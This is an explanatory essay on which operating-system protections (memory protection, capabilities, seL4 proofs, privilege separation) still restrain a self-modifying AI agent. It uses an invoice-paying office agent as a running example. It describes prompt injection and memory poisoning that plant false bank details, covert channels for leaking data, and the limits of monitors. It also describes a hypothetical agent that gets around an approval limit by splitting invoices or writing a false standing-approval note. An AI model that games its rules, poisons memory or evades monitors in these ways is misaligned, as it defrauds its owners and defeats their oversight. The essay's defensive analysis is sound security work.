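# Which computer security protections still work when the threat is the process itself

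## An agent that may rewrite itself, and five ways to restrain a program

Computer security largely means protecting a machine, and the people who share it, from the programs that run on it. The operating system does this by controlling whether a program may read a certain file, write to a certain part of memory or open a connection to a certain address. For most programs, someone can write the rules in advance by listing what the program needs and refusing everything else. A text editor, for example, doesn't need to change its own code, so the rules can forbid that.

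AI agents do not fit that arrangement well. An agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as a web search or a change to a file. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then outputs its next request. Many agents keep notes between sessions, write small programs for their own use and edit the instructions they will read in later sessions. Some experimental agents retrain the model itself. All of these are writes, and a harmful write of the same kind could change the agent in ways its owner never intended. But an owner who forbids all of them loses much of the agent's usefulness.

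Five established protections are relevant to an agent that may rewrite itself: memory protection, capability systems, write-once configuration, trusted execution environments and privilege separation. All five predate such agents. Each depends on assumptions about the program it restrains, and some of those assumptions are false for a program with a legitimate reason to change itself.

### How an operating system restrains a program

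A process is a running program, together with the memory and permissions that the operating system gives it. The idea dates from time-sharing machines, where several people's programs ran on one computer without interfering with each other. A process can access only its own memory. To reach a file or the network, it must make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs with hardware privileges that ordinary programs lack. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Unix "read" call, which handles nearly every attempt to read stored data and so lets the kernel check those attempts in one place.

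The kernel also has to determine whom the process is acting for. A principal is the identity under which the operating system grants or refuses an operation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) did much to establish the term, and also treats the principal as the unit of accountability. One person may have several principals. Someone who looks after valuable records, for example, might use one principal for that work and another, without access to the records, for everything else.

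The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but its existing defences mostly guarded against outsiders. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can run any program. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a small trusted part of the system that checks every reference a program makes (to data, devices or other programs) against a list of what that program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

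The panel applied these conditions to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, which did not meet them. The hardware confined user programs to their own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check turned off. The operating system and its supporting software totaled 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

The list in Anderson's design pairs subjects (users and programs) with objects and the kinds of access allowed. For example, an entry might allow a user to write to a particular file, but the list doesn't cover what the user writes there or why.

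A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that this base is deterministic in traditional systems. One of their examples is the no-execute bit, a mark on a region of memory that always stops the processor from running the contents as code. A model trained never to do something complies only with some probability, which varies with the input. Even if a check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the inputs on which it fails.

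Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles, four of which come up often with agents. Least privilege means that every program runs with the smallest set of permissions its job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it, so a designer's mistake tends to block legitimate access, which people notice, rather than allow improper access, which they may not. Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different parties, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

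They also saw that a permission can have permissions of its own. Finding out whether a user can read a file means checking the file's access list, then whether the user may change that list, then who may change the rule about changing it, and so on. This chain of checks matters in practice when an agent can write to its own settings.

### The agent loop, with an invoice in it

Pirch and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's definition, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and stores its memory.

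A small firm might use an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent keeps a memory file of facts like each supplier's bank account, and it can write its own scripts, such as one that extracts the total from a PDF.

When an email arrives with an invoice attached, the harness assembles the model's input: the agent's standing instructions, the relevant parts of the memory file, descriptions of the available tools, the session history and the email. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that opens the attachment. The harness parses the request, runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model. By repeating this loop, the agent reads the invoice, looks up the account, calls the payment tool and adds a line to its memory file. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when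 the loop reaches a step limit.

The model emits text, and the harness turns some of that text into system calls that run with the harness's own permissions, so the model never accesses a file directly. Everything the model reads arrives in a single list. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of the OpenClaw type, which are open-source assistants that run on the user's own machine and accept third-party extensions, and found that trusted and untrusted text shared one context in all four. For the office agent, the owner's instructions and the supplier's PDF arrive in the same context.

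### What the agent carries into the next session

An agent's self-state is everything stored that shapes its later behaviour. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) counts a file as self-state if changing it can influence what the agent later decides, which tools it uses or what it remembers, whatever the file is called. The study covers memory, instructions and configuration, but not the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its outputs.

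*Zombie Agents* (2026) includes the weights in an agent's state, which it writes as S = (θ, M), where θ is the weights and M is the external memory. In a conventional agent, S is the same before and after a session, so a malicious sentence stops affecting the agent when the session ends. A self-evolving agent computes a new state, S<sub>j+1</sub> = F(S<sub>j</sub>, C<sub>j</sub>), from the old state and the interactions C<sub>j</sub> of session j. The target for an attacker is then the part of F that updates memory, because it can save text from the session into M.

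The parts of self-state have different normal writers, and they change at very different rates.

| Part | What it holds | Who normally writes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Facts, logs of past sessions, notes on a topic | The agent, through the harness | During ordinary work, and when the harness condenses a long session |
| Instructions | The agent's role, the user's preferences, rules of conduct | The user at set-up; the harness adds tool descriptions and safety guidance | At installation, then only in some kinds of work |
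| Configuration | Runtime settings, schedules for recurring jobs | The user or an administrator; sometimes the agent, on request | When the set-up or a schedule changes |
| Tools and skills | Programs the agent can call, and written recipes for using them | Outside developers; the user or the agent installs them, and some agents write their own | When a task needs an ability the agent lacks |
| Weights | The model itself | The model's developer | When someone runs a training job; in most agents, never during use |

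As Pirch and colleagues note, the instructions steer the model's output but enforce nothing, so later text can override any safety guidance they contain. Similarly, a skill describes how to reach a goal but leaves the model to decide at the time which tools to call, so the same skill can produce different actions on different days.

Ordinary work can also change these files. Chen and colleagues ran an agent on coding, knowledge work, operations and general assistance with no attacker present, and it wrote to self-state in 32 of 60 test runs. In a larger set of 236 clean runs, the median session changed one file or other object, and the averages for the four kinds of work ranged from 0.15 to 2.09. The researchers chose the tasks to contrast with one another, not to represent real use, so the exact rates can't be assumed to hold in a real workplace. But since the agent wrote to self-state in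 about half of the test runs without an attacker, such a write alone is a poor sign of an attack.

A bad write to an agent's memory can also persist. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, observe that OpenClaw-type agents reload their memory and configuration files at every start and treat them as authoritative. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) contrasts this with an attack through a single conversation, which typically affects only that conversation. A planted entry may also become harder to spot over time. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the agent's behaviour adapts to poisoned memories until they are indistinguishable from legitimate ones. For example, if the office agent stores a false account number for a supplier and makes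 payments to that account for three months, the payment history will match the false memory.

### Two threats that reach the kernel as the same request

The first threat is an honest agent that someone else has hijacked. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel agent that queries a compromised flight-search tool. A note field in the reply tells the agent to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker, and an undefended agent could comply. A line at the foot of an invoice could hijack the office agent in the same way, by stating that the supplier has changed banks and asking for the records to be updated.

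Suppliers do change banks, though, and an agent that ignored every instruction it came across would be useless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an issue in a software project. It finds that the issue depends on a second one and sensibly summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Both are hard to establish once all the text is in one list.

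The other threat is that a model nobody has compromised may still endanger a system, because it pursues misaligned objectives or games its specification, meeting the letter of a goal in a way nobody wanted. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, lists this threat separately from prompt injection. Suppose the owner tells the office agent to clear every invoice within a day, but payments above $1,000 need a manager's approval. The agent might write a script that splits large invoices into small ones, or add a line to its memory file saying that a certain supplier has standing approval.

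The difference between the threats matters a lot for some defences. A filter on incoming email might catch the line about the new bank account, but it can't help when the idea came from the agent. The agent can also see its own tools and learns from each refusal, while an outside attacker has to guess at the office's set-up.

The kernel treats a hijacked agent the same way as one that went wrong unaided. In both the bank-account case and the standing-approval case, a process running under the agent's principal opens the memory file and appends a few dozen bytes. The kernel allows the write because the principal has permission to write to that file, just as it would allow a true note about a real change of bank. Chen and colleagues build their threat model around hijacking, but they take the hijack as given and study only what the agent can then do with its own permissions. Their reasoning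 about the operating system should therefore also apply to an agent that went wrong unaided, at least for the memory, instruction and configuration files they cover.

Many harmful acts can still be distinguished from legitimate ones. A rule can block the agent from contacting a forbidden server or altering a protected process, for example, because no legitimate task requires either. The problem is overlapping writes, where a harmful write and a legitimate one look identical to a given guard. Chen and colleagues do not claim that every attack on self-state overlaps with a legitimate update, and a guard that checks more than the principal, the file and the kind of operation may be able to tell two writes apart.

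Current designs make the overlap wider than necessary. In an ordinary operating system, the checks run below the program, where it can't change them. Pirch and colleagues found that in many OpenClaw-type agents, the model's output, the tools, the memory and the file access all operate within one trust domain. Niu and colleagues add that extensions inherit the agent's full privileges when it loads them. In an office agent built this way, a script the agent wrote has the same rights as the payment routine its developer shipped.

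Pirch and colleagues conclude that designers should treat the model as a completely untrusted component, much as an operating system treats its users, and build protections that hold whatever the model outputs. They have manipulation by outsiders in mind, but such protections don't depend on why the model produced an output, so the same standard also suits cases where the model itself is the threat.

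### Five protections and the questions they were built to answer

Memory protection controls which parts of memory a process may read, write or execute. The processor checks each access against limits that only the kernel can set. Many systems also prevent a region of memory from being writable and executable at the same time, which makes it harder for an attacker to run data as code.

In a capability system, a program can reach an object only if it has been given a capability for it. A capability is an unforgeable reference to the object together with the right to use it in stated ways. The usual alternative is ambient authority, in which a program has permissions because of who runs it, whether or not its task requires them.

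Write-once configuration is meant to stop a program from loosening the restrictions it runs under. An administrator fixes the settings before the program starts and then locks them, so that any later change requires a restart or a higher authority.

A trusted execution environment protects a program from the machine, the reverse of the usual concern. It is designed to keep code and data intact and secret even if the computer's operating system or owner is hostile. The processor prevents even the kernel from accessing a region of memory, and it can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which code and data the region held when it was loaded.

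In privilege separation, developers split a program into a large process that handles untrusted input with few permissions and a small one that holds the more powerful permissions and answers a narrow set of requests. (Separation of privilege, the two-key rule, is a different principle.) For an agent, the small process might be an update broker, a trusted process that checks changes to self-state and is the only one that can commit them. Chen and colleagues suggest a broker as one way to tell an authorised update from everything else the agent does.

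The same three questions apply to all five protections: what does each still guarantee when the agent itself is the threat, which writes can it not evaluate, and which of its assumptions no longer holds?

Ordinary file permissions are not among the five, but they show what an answer looks like. Suppose another principal owns the firm's ledger of completed payments and every folder above it, and the office agent may only read them. Even if hijacked, the agent cannot directly alter, replace or delete the ledger as long as the kernel works and nobody gives the agent the other principal's rights. The folders need protection too, because Chen and colleagues found that an agent without permission to write to a file could still delete or replace it if the agent could write to the file's folder. File permissions cannot check what the agent writes to its own memory file, including the false account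 number that decides where the next payment goes. This breaks the assumption that a principal with permission to write a file will put there only what the file's owner would accept.

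## What theory says a guard can and cannot decide

Many guards check more than file permissions do. Theorists have studied the limits of better checking since the 1970s, and the limits they find depend mostly on how much of a program's behaviour the guard can observe.

### Lampson's confined program

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, a service, on private data. Designers already knew how to stop the program from reading anything the customer hadn't given it, but it could still do its job badly or leak the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but wrong outputs at least leave the customer with evidence, which a leak usually doesn't. The confinement problem is to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak data, whatever its author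 intended.

Some leaks are obvious, such as a message to a process that the owner controls, but others are much harder to spot. A service can open and close a file in a pattern, which a second program can read one bit at a time by testing whether the file is in use. The service can encode data in the amount on its bill, since the owner must get a copy. It can also switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which another program can detect as changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, meaning one not intended for passing information.

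The office agent could leak in a similar way. Suppose it pays ten invoices a day and may choose the order. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so anyone who can observe the order could receive about 21 bits a day, enough for a six-digit passcode.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, but this rules out most useful work. Otherwise, every program it calls must be either trusted or confined too, and the customer must dictate whatever the program could vary. In the office example, the owner could make the agent pay in alphabetical order. Disguising the load on the machine may mean slowing the program down or generating fake disk traffic, so Lampson suggested that some customers would rather accept a leak and limit its rate. The harder problem is finding all the channels, which Lampson doubted anyone could do rigorously for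 a system of even moderate complexity.

Current agent sandboxes tend to exclude this problem by assumption. *Kairos* (2026), a design that checks an agent's effects as they leave its sandbox, assumes that the channels it checks are the only ones. *Sandlock* (2026), which confines agents' code on Linux, puts side channels out of scope. These are normal assumptions for practical tools, but neither system confines an agent in Lampson's sense. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) considers a harder version of Lampson's problem, with a learned agent that acts strategically in place of his service program.

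An agent with a memory file also breaks Lampson's more basic requirement that a confined program be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. Otherwise, the program could collect data and give it to its owner when the owner next called it. This requirement was easy to meet in 1973, but many agents are designed to remember, so even a perfect sandbox around each session would not confine them.

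### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied guards that watch the steps of a single run and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. They include reference monitors, firewalls and most protections in operating systems. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, and nothing the program does afterward can undo the violation.

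One enforceable policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every send in the second state. But no monitor of this kind can guarantee that a customer who has paid will receive the service. However long the customer has waited, the service could still come next, so a violation is never certain, and stopping the program wouldn't provide the service anyway.

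*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines which rules a guard can enforce when it must allow or block an agent's action before the action takes irreversible effect. The guard can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, because it only has to keep a running total. This type of guard cannot enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, but a more powerful monitor could, by holding the payment back until the confirmation appeared.

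Schneider's monitors also depend on two of Anderson's conditions, complete checking and protection from tampering, which agents often violate. If the office agent's $1,000 approval limit is in a configuration file that the agent may edit, a monitor that reads the limit from that file guarantees very little. (Working out in advance where a permission might spread is a separate problem, undecidable in general, which comes up with capability systems.)

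These monitors can't enforce policies about information flow, for a different reason. Whether a secret influences an output depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and it offers slot 11. Each offer is fine by itself, but comparing the two runs shows that the hidden reason affected the offer.

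The policy requires any two runs with the same task and the same free and busy slots to disclose the same information. A run always matches itself, so every run complies on its own. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot flag any run, so it misses every violation.

Pandey and colleagues then asked nine language models to judge such runs step by step. Eight never blocked the assistant in 30 trials each. The ninth blocked it in three, about as rarely as it blocked a harmless control. The same models mostly recognised the violation when they saw both runs together. Eight caught it every time, and one caught it in 17 of 30 trials.

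A designer who wants to detect these leaks can accept false alarms, audit the agent offline on many varied cases, or compare runs as they happen. None of the six guardrails Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. The designer can also prevent the leaks by generating the offer from the free and busy slots alone, but this requires an extra run and loses anything useful the hidden context would have added. The theorem doesn't imply that agents leak this way in practice. An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no such leak in 80 trials, so the rate in that test is below about 3.7% with 95% confidence.

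### Two writes with the same record

The same reasoning applies to single writes, including an agent's writes to its own state. Chen and colleagues separate two kinds of attack by a hijacked agent. A cross-boundary attack tries to access something the agent's job never requires, such as the user's private files, so the operating system can deny access. A self-state attack uses the same permissions and operations as the agent's normal updates to its own files, so denying those permissions and operations would also stop the normal updates.

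According to Chen and colleagues, a monitor of file operations typically records the file's path, the kind of operation, the change in size, any change to the file's permissions, and the time since the last operation on that file. They point out that if a memory file grows by 63 bytes, this record doesn't show whether the agent learned something or took in a planted falsehood.

Suppose the office agent adds one of these two lines to its memory file:

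- Harlow Ltd: invoices come from Priya Shah
- Harlow Ltd: pay into account no. 20489562

The first line is a harmless note about a contact, and the second sends Harlow's money to a thief. Each has 41 characters, so either one adds 42 bytes to the file, including the line break. Whichever line the agent appends at a given moment, the monitor receives an identical record.

Let π(x) be the record a guard receives about an operation x. The function π is a projection, because it keeps some features of the operation and drops the rest. Call the harmful write a and the legitimate write l, and suppose that they produce the same record, v:

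π(a) = π(l) = v

A guard with fixed rules bases its decision on v, so it must block both writes or allow both. If it computes a suspicion score instead, the two writes get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

Random decisions don't help either. Let q(v) be the probability that the guard blocks a write when it receives v. The guard has only v and its own coin tosses to go on, and the coin tosses don't depend on which write produced v. It follows that

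P(block | a) = q(v) = P(block | l)

For n such pairs with records v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>n</sub>, the guard's detection rate (the expected share of harmful writes it blocks) is the average of q(v<sub>1</sub>) to q(v<sub>n</sub>). Its false-alarm rate (the expected share of legitimate writes it blocks) is the same average. Because the two rates are equal on overlapping pairs, the designer can make both 10% or both 90%, but cannot raise one without raising the other.

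The alarms also don't help the owner tell which writes are harmful. If 1,000 writes share the record v and ten are harmful, a guard that blocks half of them at random will stop about five harmful writes and 495 legitimate ones. About one in a hundred of the blocked writes is harmful, the same rate the owner would have expected without a guard.

The strictest possible guard blocks everything. *MemPoison* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, included one as a control. This guard stopped every attack and every legitimate update, and the agents' accuracy on tasks that followed a legitimate update was 2.2%.

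### Three ways out, and what they cost

A guard that also reads the content can easily tell the note about Priya Shah from the new account number. *The Price of Safety* (2026) lists checks that designers apply before an agent stores a memory, such as scanning the content, requiring a verified origin, and scoring how unusual the entry is.

A guard that reads the content still can't tell from the content alone whether it is true. Suppose Harlow really has changed banks, and its new account number is 20481137. The true entry and the thief's entry now differ by a few digits, and neither looks more suspicious. A guard needs some outside source, such as a call to the supplier, to know which is right. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports the same problem with a content screen that caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless text full of trigger words. The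 screen looks for hidden instructions, but the study's attack planted plain false statements, which contain none. According to the paper, a better content-only detector probably wouldn't change the result.

Knowing the source of an instruction can help a guard decide cases that the content alone doesn't settle, but only if the guard's model can use that information. Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls in which the action and the instruction were byte-for-byte identical and only the instruction's source differed, which was the user in one case and a tool's output in the other. A judge that received only the action would score 0.5, the same as guessing. Given the source, a judge model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.967, one with 3 billion scored 0.561, and one with half a billion still scored 0.5.

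Ray's judges received correct labels, but real agents often lose them. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that summarises a hostile web page and saves the summary to memory as its own note, with no link to the page. The system has to carry the label "untrusted" through every such rewriting. Even if the labels survive, a designer has to decide how much weight to give them. *Utility Under Attack* tried adding a bonus to the relevance scores of memories from trusted sources and concluded that no size of bonus was usable under the conditions it measured.

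A judge model also makes errors of its own. Ray added a 16-token phrase about an administrator's prior approval to the text that the judges read. The share of violations missed then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges. In a separate test of 949 episodes per condition, a guard built on a 3-billion-parameter model cut successful attacks from 45 to 4. But it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the agent's task success rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

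The extra information can be as simple as a running total. In one of Pandey and colleagues' tests, an agent with permission to share a limited amount of calendar data went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs, through disclosures that were each acceptable on their own. A guard that compared each action with the agent's purpose still left 20 runs over the limit. A guard that added up the disclosures left none, and it didn't block any of the harmless control runs. Someone had to set the limit first, which is easier for calendar slots than for beliefs about suppliers.

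Chen and colleagues suggest treating a change to self-state as a separate security decision, for instance by allowing such changes only in a set update phase. Outside that phase, the agent could propose a memory but not save it. Any direct write to the memory file would then be a violation, so even a guard that received only the file's path could block it.

The overlap moves to the update step, where a reviewer (or a trusted update broker) can read the proposed line and check it against other records. This delays updates and takes the owner's attention. An agent that learns at ten in the morning that Harlow wants a purchase number on every payment can't save that for its next session until the reviewer or broker approves the note. If the reviewer is busy and approves everything, the false account number still gets through.

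The firm could divide the authority by keeping suppliers' account numbers in a register that belongs to another principal and having the payment tool take account numbers only from there. The office agent could still write "pay into account no. 20489562" in its notes, but the money would go to the account in the register. To redirect it, the agent would have to change the register, which its principal has no permission to write.

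Someone must decide in advance which facts need this treatment, and the agent can no longer handle a real change of bank alone. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* has a strict version, in which the agent may act on a memory of untrusted origin only if at least two independent trusted principals confirm it, such as an internal register and the bank, or if the user approves that particular action. Two copies of the same web page don't count. This could be tolerable for bank details but impractical for the dozens of small facts an agent might pick up in a week. Some of those facts can still do damage. For example, a false note that Harlow's invoices need no checking could lead the agent to pay one it should have queried.

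### Which guards the argument binds

The overlap argument limits only guards that work from a particular record, and only for writes that share that record. Chen and colleagues make their claim about the metadata of file operations. They say that tracking where information flows, or checking a policy with more context, may separate writes whose metadata looks identical. An operating system could host guards that do either, so the argument doesn't show that operating systems in general can't guard against self-state attacks.

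A guard that stores earlier events can also use them to tell writes apart. Two writes look identical to it only if the stored events match too.

Some harmful writes also match no legitimate write, such as deleting an instruction file that the agent never needs to delete, and a guard can block those without blocking legitimate work. How much harmful and legitimate writes overlap depends on the agent's normal work, which Chen and colleagues then measured.

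When one guard fails, a later one can still limit the damage. The monitor on the memory file may be unable to stop the false account number, but the payment tool can enforce Ray's daily cap without checking whether the number is genuine. With a cap of $5,000 per recipient, the thief's account can receive at most $5,000 a day, whatever the memory file contains. A thief with ten accounts could collect ten times as much, so the firm would also want a cap on the day's total, stored where the agent can't edit it.

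## Capability systems and the proofs behind them

A payment cap or a register of account numbers protects the firm only while the agent cannot change it. File permissions can stop the agent from changing it directly, but the owner also has to consider every other program that might make the change for the agent, and every tool or helper the agent might create. Capability systems make these routes easier to trace. Researchers have also proved that programs running on one such system, the seL4 kernel, cannot exceed the authority they hold.

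### Two ways to store the same permissions

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represent permissions as an access matrix, with a row for each program or user and a column for each object. The office might have this one:

| | Agent's notes | Supplier register | Payments ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office agent | read, write | read | read |
| Payment tool | none | read | read, write |
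| Bookkeeper | read | read, write | read |

Most operating systems store the matrix by column. Each file has an access list of the principals that may use it. When a program asks for a file by name, the kernel checks whether the program's principal is on the list. Programs on such a system therefore have ambient authority. A capability system stores the matrix by row. Each program holds its own capabilities, and to read the register, it must present the capability for it.

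*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) explains that the seL4 kernel stores capabilities in memory that no program can access. A program refers to a capability by its position in that store, so a made-up position number works only if the kernel has already put a capability there.

A program can pass a capability to another program in a message, but only over a channel for which it has the Grant right. It can also weaken the capability before passing it. According to Heiser (2026), a program in *seL4* can derive a new capability from one it holds, with the same rights or fewer. The owner can revoke a capability at any time, which also cancels any copies the owner has delegated.

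Suppose the office agent has written a script that extracts totals from PDFs. On an ordinary system, the script runs under the agent's principal, so it can open everything the agent can, including the agent's notes. On a capability system, the agent could derive a read-only capability for one invoice, pass it to the script, and revoke it once the script has returned the total. A malicious PDF that took over the script could make it report a false total but not change the agent's notes. The script would still keep whatever it had read before the revocation.

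### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they made the compiler record them in a file in SYSX and gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

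The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, which it was, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse all names in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. If it refused only the billing file, someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when its author wrote it, but became unsafe when somebody gave the compiler a new permission.

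The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission for SYSX, and couldn't indicate which one to use for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks in this way into using its authority for them. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two sources, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file grew to fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

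In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't pass one to the compiler. Each capability both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so the compiler doesn't need to check file names.

The office agent is much like the compiler. It uses its owner's authority while working on text from strangers, and that text can include file names, account numbers or whole instructions. An invoice might contain a request to save a copy under the name of the agent's own instruction file. With access lists, the write succeeds if the agent's principal may change that file. With capabilities, the designer could have a separate tool save attachments and give it a capability for the attachments folder alone, so that the name in the invoice would carry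 no authority.

Heiser writes that seL4's capabilities protect it from confused-deputy attacks. That is reasonable for a compiler, whose code fixes which capability goes with which output. An agent's model makes that choice each time it acts, and its input can include text from strangers. If one process holds capabilities for both the attachments folder and the instruction file, an injected instruction can still lead it to use the wrong one. The protection therefore depends on how the designer divides capabilities among processes.

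### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that contains only the few functions that need hardware privileges. It has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. The central proof, which researchers completed in 2009, establishes that the C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. It took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, according to Heiser, and a computer program checked it. For some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so a faulty compiler can't undermine the result.

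A kernel could match its specification perfectly and still be insecure because the specification itself is flawed. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, therefore proves two properties of seL4's access control. The proofs start from a policy, a diagram that labels each component (one or more programs) and uses arrows to show what each component may do to the others.

Let P be the set of arrows in the policy, and let A(s) be the authority that components actually have when the system is in state s. Suppose that A(s) ⊆ P, meaning that nobody has more authority than the policy allows, and that component c then makes a kernel call that takes the system from s to s′. Under some conditions on the policy, two things follow:

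- Every difference between s and s′ is one that P allows c to cause. This is integrity.
- A(s′) ⊆ P. This is authority confinement.

Authority confinement restores the starting assumption for the next call, so the bound still holds after a million calls.

The proof covers every call that c could make, in any order and for any reason, without referring to c's code. Sewell and colleagues had in mind components too large to verify, such as a copy of Linux with millions of lines. A language model is also far too complicated to verify in this way, but a more intelligent model can only make different calls, and the theorem covers them all. As long as the proof's conditions hold, a superhuman agent with a read-only capability for the supplier register is as unable to write to it as a text editor with the same capability, though the agent might still persuade the bookkeeper to make the change.

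The theorem doesn't stop an agent from changing itself. The policy has to give each component full authority over its own parts, and Sewell and colleagues assume that components may "reconfigure themselves arbitrarily". If the agent's notes, scripts and instructions are all inside its component, the agent can rewrite them all, and the theorem limits only what the agent can do to the rest of the system. To protect one of those files, the owner has to put it in a different component.

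Components with power over others have to be verified separately. Sewell and colleagues describe a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks that must not exchange data. An untrusted copy of Linux routes the traffic, and a small manager program deletes that copy and starts a fresh one whenever the terminal changes networks. The theorem covers the router, but the manager needs enough authority to break the policy, so someone has to verify its code. A program that builds helpers for an agent and connects them to the rest of the system needs the same scrutiny.

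### What has to be true for the proofs to hold

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the project's assumptions. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code, which the proofs don't cover, must be correct. Devices that write directly to memory, as many network cards do, must be absent or work correctly, because they could overwrite the kernel. A graphics processor that runs the agent's model on the same machine would normally be one of these devices.

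The confidentiality proof establishes that components can't learn information without permission, but it covers the kernel's storage and not how long operations take. An agent could therefore still leak a secret through timing, using the kind of covert channel Lampson described. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work on closing this gap that was still under way in June 2026. The gap doesn't affect integrity, so an agent can't use timing to write where it has no authority.

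The proofs also apply only to particular versions of the kernel on particular processors, and so far only when it runs on a single core. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August 2026. In June it had proved seL4's newer real-time version correct on RISC-V processors, with a proof for 64-bit Arm to follow. Alhindi's experimental system for running AI agents uses a debug build of the real-time version on emulated Arm hardware, so the proofs don't yet cover it.

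The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. A very capable agent would do better to look for a hardware fault or a bug in the start-up code than to attack the verified part. It could also exploit a mistake in the policy. If a developer accidentally gives the agent a write capability for the register, the kernel will allow the writes without violating the theorem.

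### Where a permission could end up

An agent that creates tools and helpers makes it harder to know in advance who might eventually obtain a permission. Harrison and colleagues called this question the safety problem, which is unrelated to Schneider's safety properties. In their model, a system has a finite set of commands. Each command checks the access matrix for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another program the right to read it.

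"Protection in Operating Systems" proved that no algorithm can determine, for every set of commands and every starting access matrix, whether a given right could reach a program that shouldn't have it.

*The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines the proof, which constructs a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Rights in the matrix record the contents of the machine's memory, each command carries out a step, and creating a new row adds memory. The forbidden right appears only if the machine stops. An algorithm for the safety problem could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

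The create commands are essential to this argument. Without them, the matrix has a fixed size. Five programs, ten objects and three kinds of right give 150 yes-or-no entries, so there are at most 2<sup>150</sup> (about 10<sup>45</sup>) possible matrices. An algorithm could check them all in principle, although the lecture slides *Decidability* (2014) class the problem as PSPACE-complete, which means that the worst cases probably take far too long. Banning deletion instead leaves the problem undecidable, according to the same slides. An agent that writes its own tools constantly creates new objects, so it falls under the undecidable case.

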